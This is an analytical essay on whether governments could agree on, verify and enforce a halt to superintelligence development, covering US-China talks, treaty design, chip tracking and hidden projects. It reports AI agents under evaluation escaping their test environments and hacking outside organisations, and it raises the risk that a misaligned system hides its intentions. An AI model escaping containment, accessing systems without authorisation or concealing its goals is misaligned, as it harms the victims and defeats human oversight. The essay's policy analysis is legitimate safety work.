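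His administration's main agreement with the AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, is voluntary. It calls for internal and external reviews, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord might help a later government find out what companies are doing, but it doesn't commit the present one to limiting them.

The economic cost of a halt gives any president a reason to hesitate, though people can overstate that cost. Under MIRI's agreement, existing models would stay in use, and Casar promised that his bill would not take away anyone's ChatGPT. But a halt would give up further improvements. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a long halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. The financial losses would fall first on AI companies, their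 investors and the places that expect to profit from data centres. Their losses would be visible immediately, unlike a catastrophe that the halt had prevented.

Many voters might not mind slower progress. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said that the government should make protecting workers a priority, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Whether economic losses deter leaders from seeking a halt therefore depends mainly on how dangerous they believe AI is. A president who accepted Scher and colleagues' 10% chance of extinction would probably not be deterred by a fall in the stock market, while one who thought the warnings were exaggerated would have no reason to accept even a small loss.

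### Whether a frightening incident would create the will

Many people expect a disaster or a near miss to change governments' minds. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thinks major legislation or global cooperation is unlikely until major incidents occur. The summer of 2026 is a first test of whether such incidents change governments' minds.

In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also reached four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a company.

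Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and Sanders's office cited the incidents as the reason for the ban bill. Ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the incidents a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), but their main request was for the companies to coordinate on pacing. The White House produced a task force to keep America in the lead, an incident hotline with China, and the voluntary accord.

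Congress went into recess before the November elections without passing any of the new bills. No federal rule required a company to stop training, and Trump opposed international limits as firmly in November as he had in September.

The US government can restrain AI companies when it wants to. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Officials acted because of what they thought these models could do, not because of the attack on Hugging Face. This government may respond more to a demonstration of dangerous capability than to a loss of control. But restricting who may use a finished model is a much smaller step than stopping development of the next one.

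The incident had more effect on people who were already worried. It was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. Mowshowitz had thought it was too early to force companies to slow down, but after the incident thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its models.

All this is weak evidence about what a worse incident would do, because the attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. Suppose that under one theory, an attack like this has a 10% chance of leading a government to seek a halt within four months, and that under a rival theory, in which incidents change nothing, the chance is 1%. Someone who found the theories equally plausible beforehand should now favour the rival by only 52% to 48%. If a much larger attack also led no government to seek a halt, that would be far stronger evidence against the idea that fear creates political will. Amodei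 worries that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The incident that creates the political will for a halt has to be bad enough to frighten a president, mild enough for the world to recover from, and early enough for a halt to work. Such an incident isn't guaranteed to happen. If Kokotajlo is right that a capable misaligned system might hide its intentions, visible incidents could even become rarer as the danger grew.

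Fear also doesn't necessarily lead to a halt. After a serious attack, a government could tighten security, punish the company responsible or take control of its models, all of which would require less sacrifice than stopping AI progress. Most of the measures politicians proposed in 2026 were of this kind. Frightened officials might also decide that their own country needs better AI to defend itself, in which case the attack would intensify the race.

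### A treaty that takes effect only if the danger is confirmed

A conditional treaty is meant to win over governments that are unwilling to halt AI work now. States would promise to pause the riskiest work if an agreed body later found that the risk had become unacceptable. Until then, companies could carry on. Governments that disagree about the danger could all sign, since one that considers the warnings exaggerated should expect never to have to pause. States could also use the waiting period to build the inspection system, which is close to what the July signatories asked for.

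The finding would be difficult to make, because someone has to decide what counts as unacceptable and evaluators have to recognise it in time. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who signed the July letter wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. A body that required proof of danger might therefore never make the finding. If it required proof of safety instead, it might make the finding on the first day, and the treaty would become an ordinary halt. Governments that understood this would fight over the standard of proof before signing.

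The parties would then have to keep their promise when they had the most to lose by stopping, because their systems would be more valuable than when they signed. Sanders's office complains that AI companies have made similar promises to pause if safety falls behind, but have done nothing meaningful to back them up.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 5% chance of seeking an immediate halt and a 30% chance of seeking a conditional treaty. If the other states sign the treaty, there is a 50% chance that the body makes its finding in time and, if it does, a 50% chance that the parties pause. The conditional route then has a 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%, chance of producing a pause, before counting the difficulty of getting signatures. The government is six times as likely to seek the conditional treaty as the immediate halt, but the treaty route is only one and a half times as likely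 to produce a pause. If the chance of a timely finding were 25%, the treaty route's chance would fall to 3.75%, below that of the immediate halt. An analyst who counts a conditional treaty as success at the first step must therefore include the timely finding and the parties' compliance later in the chain.

### What would justify 5% or 40%

A forecaster can split the first step by whether a shocking but survivable incident happens before the deadline. The figures below are invented to show what someone would have to believe to reach each answer.

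| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an incident in time | 15% | 60% |
| Chance that a government seeks a halt after it | 25% | 60% |
| Chance that a government seeks a halt without it | 1.5% | 10% |
| Chance that a government seeks a halt | 5% | 40% |

The low estimate is 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.015. Replacing any one of its three inputs with its value from the high estimate raises the result only to between 10% and 16%, so a forecaster needs to be fairly optimistic about all three to reach 40%.

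The low estimate depends largely on short timelines, which leave little time for an incident and make it likely that Trump, who has rejected much weaker measures, will be the American president who has to decide. The estimate also fits the view that the response to Hugging Face was typical and that alarm will mostly produce audits and voluntary promises.

A forecaster who puts the chance that a leading government seeks a halt at 40% would probably expect superintelligence to arrive well into the 2030s, after at least one change of president and several more incidents, each worse than the last. Polls and the quick shift of opinion inside the companies during 2026 give this view some support. The forecaster might also think Trump's position is less fixed than it sounds, perhaps because he would like credit for a historic deal with China.

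Beijing could also be the first to decide to seek a halt, but there is much less public evidence about that. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. But Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, so hostility to his plan is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would see a halt that bound both countries equally. A forecaster who thinks Chinese leaders privately fear losing control of AI has a reason to set the probability above the estimate for Washington alone.

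## Whether the United States and China agree, and who else must join

The second step begins once the United States or China has asked the other for a halt. It succeeds if both accept binding limits on AI development and enough other countries join that nobody outside the agreement can carry on. All the talks so far have been between governments that both want to keep developing AI, so they are weaker evidence about this step than they first appear.

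### What each side gains and fears

Both countries would be safer if both stopped, but each fears being the only one to stop. Whether they can make a deal depends heavily on how likely each thinks loss of control is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a joint halt is worth 0 to each country, winning a race to a controllable superintelligence is worth +10, and losing that race is worth −10. If anyone loses control, both countries get −90. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

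A government that puts the chance of losing control at 5% would gain by cheating on a halt, because racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or +5. At 20%, racing alone is worth −10, so the government would rather keep the halt. But if it were sure the other side was racing, it would race too, because stopping alone is worth −26 and racing is worth −18. So to keep the halt, it also has to believe the other side will probably comply.

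| Chance of losing control, in the government's view | Value of racing alone | The government complies if it puts the chance that the other side is cheating below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | (it never complies) |
| 12% | −2 | 19% |
| 20% | −10 | 56% |
| 30% | −20 | 74% |

The more a government fears AI, the more doubt it can accept about whether its rival will comply. One that is only mildly worried needs something close to proof, so the less frightened government limits the chance of a deal. These figures are based on the assumption that the danger is the same whether one country races or two. If a country racing alone could go slowly and carefully, cheating would be safer and more tempting than the table indicates.

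Which country is ahead also matters. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race. With the same payoffs, it prefers a joint halt to a joint race only if it thinks the chance of losing control is above about 6%. China, which expects to lose, prefers the joint halt at any level of risk. Beijing should therefore find it easier to accept an American request for a halt than Washington would find it to accept a Chinese one, provided that Beijing believes the Americans mean it.

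### The talks so far

The United States and China first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in California in 2023, and they sent delegations to Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to American export controls. That November, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The accord restricts only that use of AI and does not limit which models either country can train.

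The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing. It changed its mind because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. This is some of the best evidence for the common cause described earlier, since one event worried both governments within weeks, although it led them towards a hotline rather than limits on AI.

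The United States and China held their first formal AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of dialogue in November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the channel, each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

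Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, but it mentions no limit on development. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent also said that competition for AI supremacy will continue and that American companies need to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military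 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides had confirmed the November round of dialogue for the 27th, and on the 24th Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. Knowing would not much change the estimated probability of a halt, because the plans for the meeting were modest. Bessent expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

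On the gradual path that MIRI describes, early steps include direct channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Washington and Beijing have agreed to build a channel, but not to tell each other about training runs, let alone limit them. Disputes over other issues could also disrupt the dialogue. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng lead it alongside the trade talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

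Specialists who follow these talks expect little more from them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows at present. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan's judgement is not a direct estimate of this step's probability, however, because he is describing a future in which, most likely, neither government ever asks for a halt.

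### What China has said

Chinese officials often say they want to cooperate on AI safety, but they also say the United States is using its control of chips to hold China back. On 1 December 2026 China's commerce ministry complained that American rules on advanced chips and on renting computing power abroad were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, as UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* reports. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

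The ministry was complaining about one-sided rules, so its complaint is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a limit on both countries. But it suggests Beijing would ask whether a halt would keep America ahead, as it would if existing models stayed in use and the chip controls stayed in place. A serious American offer would probably have to include a concession on chips, but in November the Commerce Department moved the other way and tightened the rules on remote access. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes the change as a new source of friction that the two sides have to manage.

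Supporting cooperation on AI also doesn't mean supporting a halt. 吳 reports in *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕* that Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a forum in Shenzhen that AI should be mainly a field for cooperation and that the two countries should stop stretching the idea of national security. In the same remarks, Cui called it normal for every country to want to develop better and faster.

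There are signs that Beijing takes loss of control more seriously than its delegation did in Geneva. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November dialogue could cover. The account wanted the two sides to define a severe loss of control and to settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. It also wanted more countries to have a say. The commentary is not government policy, and reporting an escaped model is much easier than agreeing not to build one. Still, the two governments are unlikely to agree on a halt to prevent loss of control unless they can agree on what it means.

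How much China would give up by stopping is unclear, because people disagree about what it is trying to build. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that China is focused on spreading AI through its economy, while American companies chase general intelligence. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China chose this focus. He thinks China is behind, and points out that leaders of its top AI companies complain about a lack of compute and some say they may never catch up.

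Beijing would give up little in a halt if Kennedy is right, but it might see no reason to accept foreign inspectors to stop an American project. If Remler is right, a halt would spare China a race it expects to lose, and Chinese leaders would have to wonder why the side that was winning had offered it. American negotiators are suspicious too, and some in Washington believe that Beijing pleaded weakness in earlier talks, such as those on joining the World Trade Organization, and won concessions that America came to regret.

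### What a treaty would ask of the Chinese state

China could want a halt but still reject a particular draft agreement. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would license smaller ones, and could stop training runs or dissolve companies. One critic found this independence unrealistic in China, because regulators there answer to the Party and face pressure from ministries, local governments and favoured companies.

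Local officials could also undermine a halt, since their careers depend on growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a province that hosts a leading AI company would have similar reasons to help it hide a training run.

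The critic proposes that regulators be required to be competent and checked by outsiders, rather than independent. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with domestic agencies inside Party-led ministries and international inspectors alongside them. The proposal is reasonable, and it shows that negotiations could continue even if the United States refused to trust Chinese regulators. But international inspectors would be harder to accept in AI companies than in power stations, because the companies' methods are commercially and militarily valuable.

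Restoring China's access to foreign chips as part of an agreement will be worth less to China each year as it learns to make its own. Bessent says China has been ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may legally buy while it builds its own industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has something to offer.

### Whether a coalition is enough

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt can work even if some countries stay out, because so few can supply the hardware, though it accepts that one reckless project anywhere could be fatal. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them in only a couple of plants in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the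 chips need.

If the United States, China and their close allies joined, they could refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Members would gather their own chips into monitored clusters so that outsiders couldn't rent them remotely. The chips outsiders already held would wear out or become obsolete. To stop researchers from moving to a country that hadn't signed, members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad.

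MIRI also proposes incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services. If they moved towards superintelligence, they would face sanctions, followed by cyberattacks on their projects and the seizure or destruction of their hardware.

On this argument, far fewer countries must agree. A country with no advanced chips and no way to make them can join later. But a few countries become almost indispensable, which gives each of them bargaining power.

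The Netherlands is one example. Its foreign minister has opposed an American bill to tighten controls on chip-making equipment for China and says that export controls are a Dutch decision, according to Elbalad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The bill targets an important market for the Dutch equipment maker ASML, so a halt that China had joined would be a different request. A halt could still cost ASML much of its business, because demand for the best chips would fall sharply if the world stopped training larger models.

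MIRI lists Taiwan among the countries that the agreement needs, but Beijing doesn't accept that Taiwan is a country. Drafters could probably avoid this problem, since Taiwan takes part in APEC as an economy without China recognising it as a state. A similar arrangement for the halt would be harder to sustain if inspectors from a body that included China wanted to enter TSMC's plants.

A halt can't leave out China. A coalition of only the United States and its allies would amount to a stricter version of the present export controls, and China has its own chip industry, many skilled researchers and models not far behind the best. The coalition argument therefore resolves the worry about other countries, but a halt still depends on the United States and China agreeing.

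The weakest part of MIRI's case may be its comparison with nuclear weapons. The Technical Governance Team cites the crippling sanctions that most of the world imposed on North Korea as an example of how to deal with a country that defies a ban, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. The world has survived that, but on MIRI's own view it wouldn't survive one superintelligence built in defiance of a ban. The best reply is that North Korea could mine and enrich uranium at home, whereas no country can make advanced chips entirely at home. This reply is strong today, but it weakens as algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips a dangerous project needs. MIRI acknowledges this when it urges governments to start building the coalition now.

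Threats also work badly against some of the countries that might stay out. Bombing a data centre would be a grave act even in a small state, and in Russia it would risk nuclear war. A coalition would need Russia to join, or at least to remain so short of chips that nobody had to consider attacking it.

### How long negotiations take

Even two willing governments need time to write an agreement and bring it into force. Past arms treaties took from under two years to about seventeen years.

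| Treaty | Talks began | Signing | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (nuclear tests above ground) | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| SALT I (US and Soviet long-range missiles) | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
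| INF (US and Soviet medium-range missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 |
| START I (US and Soviet long-range weapons) | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (all nuclear tests) | January 1994 | September 1996 | not in force |
| New START (US and Russian long-range weapons) | spring 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 |

The seven treaties that took effect did so a median of about five years after talks began. The list makes diplomacy look more successful than it is, because it leaves out negotiations that never produced a treaty. On the other hand, none of these governments thought that the weapons would escape human control and kill everyone if the talks took too long.

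Oliver Guest forecast in 2023 that the United States and China would need about four years to negotiate limits on dangerous training runs after their policymakers became alarmed enough to consider extreme measures. He gave a 70% chance that the agreement would then enter into force within six months. His four-year estimate fits the historical record fairly well, but the 70% looks high, since only three of the eight treaties in the table entered into force that quickly.

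Another forecast from 2023 built on Guest's. Its author would have guessed that negotiations would take one or two years, but deferred to Guest's estimate of four and added perhaps 6 to 12 months for inspections to start working. The forecast gave at least a 40% chance that governments would have enough time before an agreement stopped being useful. It put the chance that policymakers were already sufficiently alarmed in 2023 at 44% for the United States and slightly over half for China. Three years later, neither government has proposed anything like a halt, so the four years of negotiations have probably not begun.

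If a government asked for a halt in early 2028 and the negotiations took the median five years, the agreement would take effect in 2033. That would be too late if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but soon enough if it would otherwise arrive in 2038.

Preparation could shorten the wait. American, Soviet and British negotiators settled the text of the Partial Test Ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, after learning where they disagreed during nearly five years of failed attempts at a broader ban. New START was quick partly because START I had already established how to count and inspect the weapons. The present dialogue could help prepare for a halt in the same way, even if it produces nothing impressive in the meantime, but only if the two sides begin to discuss how each can check what the other is training.

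The other is to stop first and negotiate afterwards, as countries do in Plan A. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried this in 1958, when they suspended nuclear tests during negotiations. The suspension lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. An AI freeze without inspections would be harder to trust, because a training run is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. Two frightened governments might accept one for a year or so, and given the payoffs described earlier, they could do so even with considerable doubt about each other.

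A forecaster could estimate this step by starting with the chance that the second government is also seriously alarmed by the time the first asks for a halt. Suppose that chance is 70%, and that the two governments agree 60% of the time if the second is alarmed and only 10% of the time if it is not. The chance of agreement is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. If there is a 70% chance that they finish negotiating in time or freeze training while they talk, the probability of the step is about 32%. Someone who expects Beijing to see a trap in almost any American offer might use 40%, 40% and 5% for the first three figures and 50% for the last, which gives about 10%.

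## Whether violations are detected and stopped

The third step, enforcement, succeeds if nobody builds a dangerous system while the agreement is in force. This can happen because nobody tries, or because other countries detect any attempt and stop it early enough. Most of the technical research is about detection. Stopping a project may be harder, especially if it belongs to one of the two governments that lead the agreement.

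### What the parties would have to enforce

MIRI's draft agreement gives the fullest list of rules that inspectors would have to check. It limits training by the total number of operations a run uses:

| Operations (FLOP) | Training a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
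| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

The limit on further training is lower, presumably because improving one of today's best models takes much less computing than training a new one. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They chose cautious ones because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

Governments can't apply these limits to hardware they don't know about, so the draft also regulates chips. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals but would cover every supercomputer. Running nonstop at full rated speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and real training runs are slower. They would reach 10²²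 in about a week, though. The rule therefore makes it much harder to hide a banned run than a smaller run that is supposed to be monitored.

The draft also bans research that would make the agreement harder to verify, and research on methods for building frontier models, since better methods would let developers get around a limit on computing. Scher and colleagues want to keep these bans narrow, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors could check compliance indirectly. Monitored training runs would be allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in one would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

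If someone exceeds the training limits without authorisation, members would have to assume that the aim is superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. Members could respond first with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and then with measures to disrupt the project, up to and including force.

The decision-making rules look weaker. An Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are inspections of places where one country suspects another of cheating. The council at first consists of only the United States and China and can act only by consensus, so either country seems able to block an inspection of its own sites, which is where the other would most want to look. Each country would still have its satellites and other intelligence sources, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious. But sanctions or force are much harder to justify with a suspicion than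 with an inspector's report.

### What inspectors can see

Counting AI chips is a good way to check for violations. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it. The chips are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and only a few factories make them. Most are in data centres whose size and power use make them hard to hide.

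*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors should concentrate on chips rather than buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so a country could use many small data centres instead of a conspicuous one. If inspectors track each chip from the factory, they rely less on recognising secret data centres from above.

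Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out how they are being used, because a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. One solution is for the data centre to keep a log of its work and for inspectors to rerun a sample to check that the log is accurate. If the verified work takes up nearly all of the chips' time, too little remains for a forbidden training run. Another solution is to restrict how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. Answering questions in text requires little communication between groups, but training a large model across many groups requires a lot.

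These methods are at different stages of development. Except for the news about Nvidia, the table follows Scher and Thiergart's assessment from 2024.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | That declared chips stay where they are | Could start at once |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret research, hidden sites | Could start at once |
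| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the groups can't train a large model together | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip is doing, without revealing company secrets | Under two years for one version, which could be added to existing chips |
| Chips that report their own location | Where chips are, without visits | Needs better protection against tampering; Nvidia deployed location tracking in November 2026 |
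| Rerunning a sample of declared work | That the data centre's log is honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

Nvidia's tracking is meant to make smuggling harder, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The tracking would have to meet a much higher standard under a halt, because a government trying to defeat it could use far more money and expertise than a smuggler could.

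Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, although most of the methods they studied need years of development. Physical access can make up for missing technology. A government that lets foreign inspectors work permanently inside its data centres can prove a lot today. If it keeps them out, or hides its companies' methods from them, it may have to wait for better devices. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the verification technology that Plan A relies on would take one to two years to get ready. Engineers could finish it during the negotiations if somebody pays for it early. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues were still urging the American government to speed up this work, though they weren't sure that slowing AI down was worthwhile.

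Research is much harder to observe than chips, because someone can work out a better training method without using many chips or much power. MIRI argues that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so governments can interview them, gather intelligence on them and reward whistleblowers. This might work well for companies but would work less well for a secret state project whose staff could go to prison for talking. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project also needs fewer people who might report it.

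This last trend causes a bigger problem for MIRI's draft, which mainly controls training and leaves people free to use existing models. Scher and colleagues say that if developers had already trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people use models, which would require more invasive measures. If Amodei is right that AI systems are already helping to build their successors, inspectors may soon have to check what millions of running copies are working on, or accept that some are doing forbidden research.

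A halt avoids one of the hardest kinds of verification, because a limit on training mostly concerns data centres rather than mobile devices such as weapons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in such devices, since no military wants a rival to examine them.

### How large a secret project could be

Nobody has an accurate count of China's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one that added up every known source of chips and one that worked backwards from what Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the researchers were confident only that this was right to within a factor of ten. Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's supply.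 If both figures are roughly right, smugglers have brought in the equivalent of more than half a million H100s.

Lapses at factories can matter even more than smuggling. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how TSMC failed to do basic checks on a customer and made about 3 million chip components that went to Huawei through a proxy company. Together, the components provided about as much computing power as a million H100s.

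Hiding chips would be much harder under a halt than under American export controls. China has strong reasons to evade the controls, which are meant to hold it back, and no inspectors count the chips inside its data centres. Under an agreement, China would help run the inspections, and inspectors would be in the factories. But a halt would also set a stricter standard. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad applies once Chinese companies get access to the equivalent of about 760 H100s in a data centre, almost fifty times MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* adds that nobody knows whether the Commerce Department will enforce even this looser rule.

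The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. Alexander's figure, that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

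In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. The interval therefore runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a middle estimate of 1.5 million. In the branch where China has a secret project, the project has about 500,000. These numbers don't account for the chance that the project is discovered later.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project of this kind would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. This baffled one reader, because the deal in the scenario begins only about a year before an open race would have reached it. The reply was that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the secret project would have very little. Without the deal, about half of the world's 200 million chips would have gone to AI research, so a project with 500,000 would have one two-hundredth as many.

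A rough calculation supports the reply. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, criticises the plan in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, go about five times as fast. Applying this in reverse gives the following times:

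| Hidden H100-equivalents | If an open race would take one year | If an open race would take three months |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 40 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 million | 19 years | 5 years |
| 2.8 million | 12 years | 3 years |

These times are probably too long, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research. A secret project could copy new methods instead of discovering them, including methods the authorities had judged too dangerous to use. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this by letting capability grow mainly through more computing power, which doesn't leak to a secret project as methods do.

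The table also shows why the starting date matters so much. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each year of finding a hidden project. If the project needs twelve years, they have a 72% chance of finding it in time, but if it needs three, they have only a 27% chance. Assuming a constant 10% probably makes the 72% somewhat too high, because a project that survives its first few years is likely to be one of the better hidden ones. The AI Futures Project expects inspection to improve, and in its scenario better lie detectors and monitoring devices make everyone very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. Some of that technology may never work well enough. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

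These estimates need adjusting before they are applied to MIRI's agreement. A hidden project with 500,000 H100s, running at half their rated speed, could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in just over an hour, and one with 20,000 H100s could do so in a little more than a day. Under Plan A, legitimate companies would stay far ahead of such a project, but under a strict halt everyone else would stop advancing and it could build the most capable model in the world. However, a strict halt would also leave it no new published methods to copy. If the halt began years before anyone could build superintelligence, the project would also have much more progress to make before it could build one.

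### Acting on uncertain evidence

Governments enforcing a halt might have a stronger motive than those that failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, because superintelligence built anywhere could kill their own people. But they would often have worse evidence. A nuclear test is unmistakable, whereas unusual power use at a data centre or a chip shipment that doesn't match the records could have an innocent explanation.

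Suppose one government thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is cheating. Its monitoring system raises an alarm 80% of the time when there is a violation and 5% of the time when there isn't. After an alarm, it should put the chance of cheating at 64%. If it had started at 2%, it should put the chance at only about 25%. Demanding an inspection would be reasonable on that evidence, but an attack would be very hard to justify.

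A halt can tolerate slow investigation if a violator needs years to build anything dangerous. MIRI's agreement would leave existing chips in use under supervision, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a country might then move quickly if it openly abandoned the agreement. Members could prevent this by dismantling the chips and the factories, as in one variant of Plan S. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people wouldn't lose the benefits of existing AI, and because Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

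They also describe how a suspected but unproven violation could destroy the agreement. A government that fears a secret foreign project could decide its best option is to withdraw and build superintelligence itself.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* needs a faster response to violations than MIRI's agreement does, because it allows computing power to accumulate and a violator could therefore advance very quickly. Under the plan, the world deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side puts its data centres where the other can destroy them. In Davidson's summary, nearly all American data centres are in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones are in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If either side caught the other cheating, it could stop sending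 the messages and bomb the other's data centres.

Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that this threat would work. He questions how quickly countries could detect a violation and destroy the data centres, and whether they would choose to destroy them.

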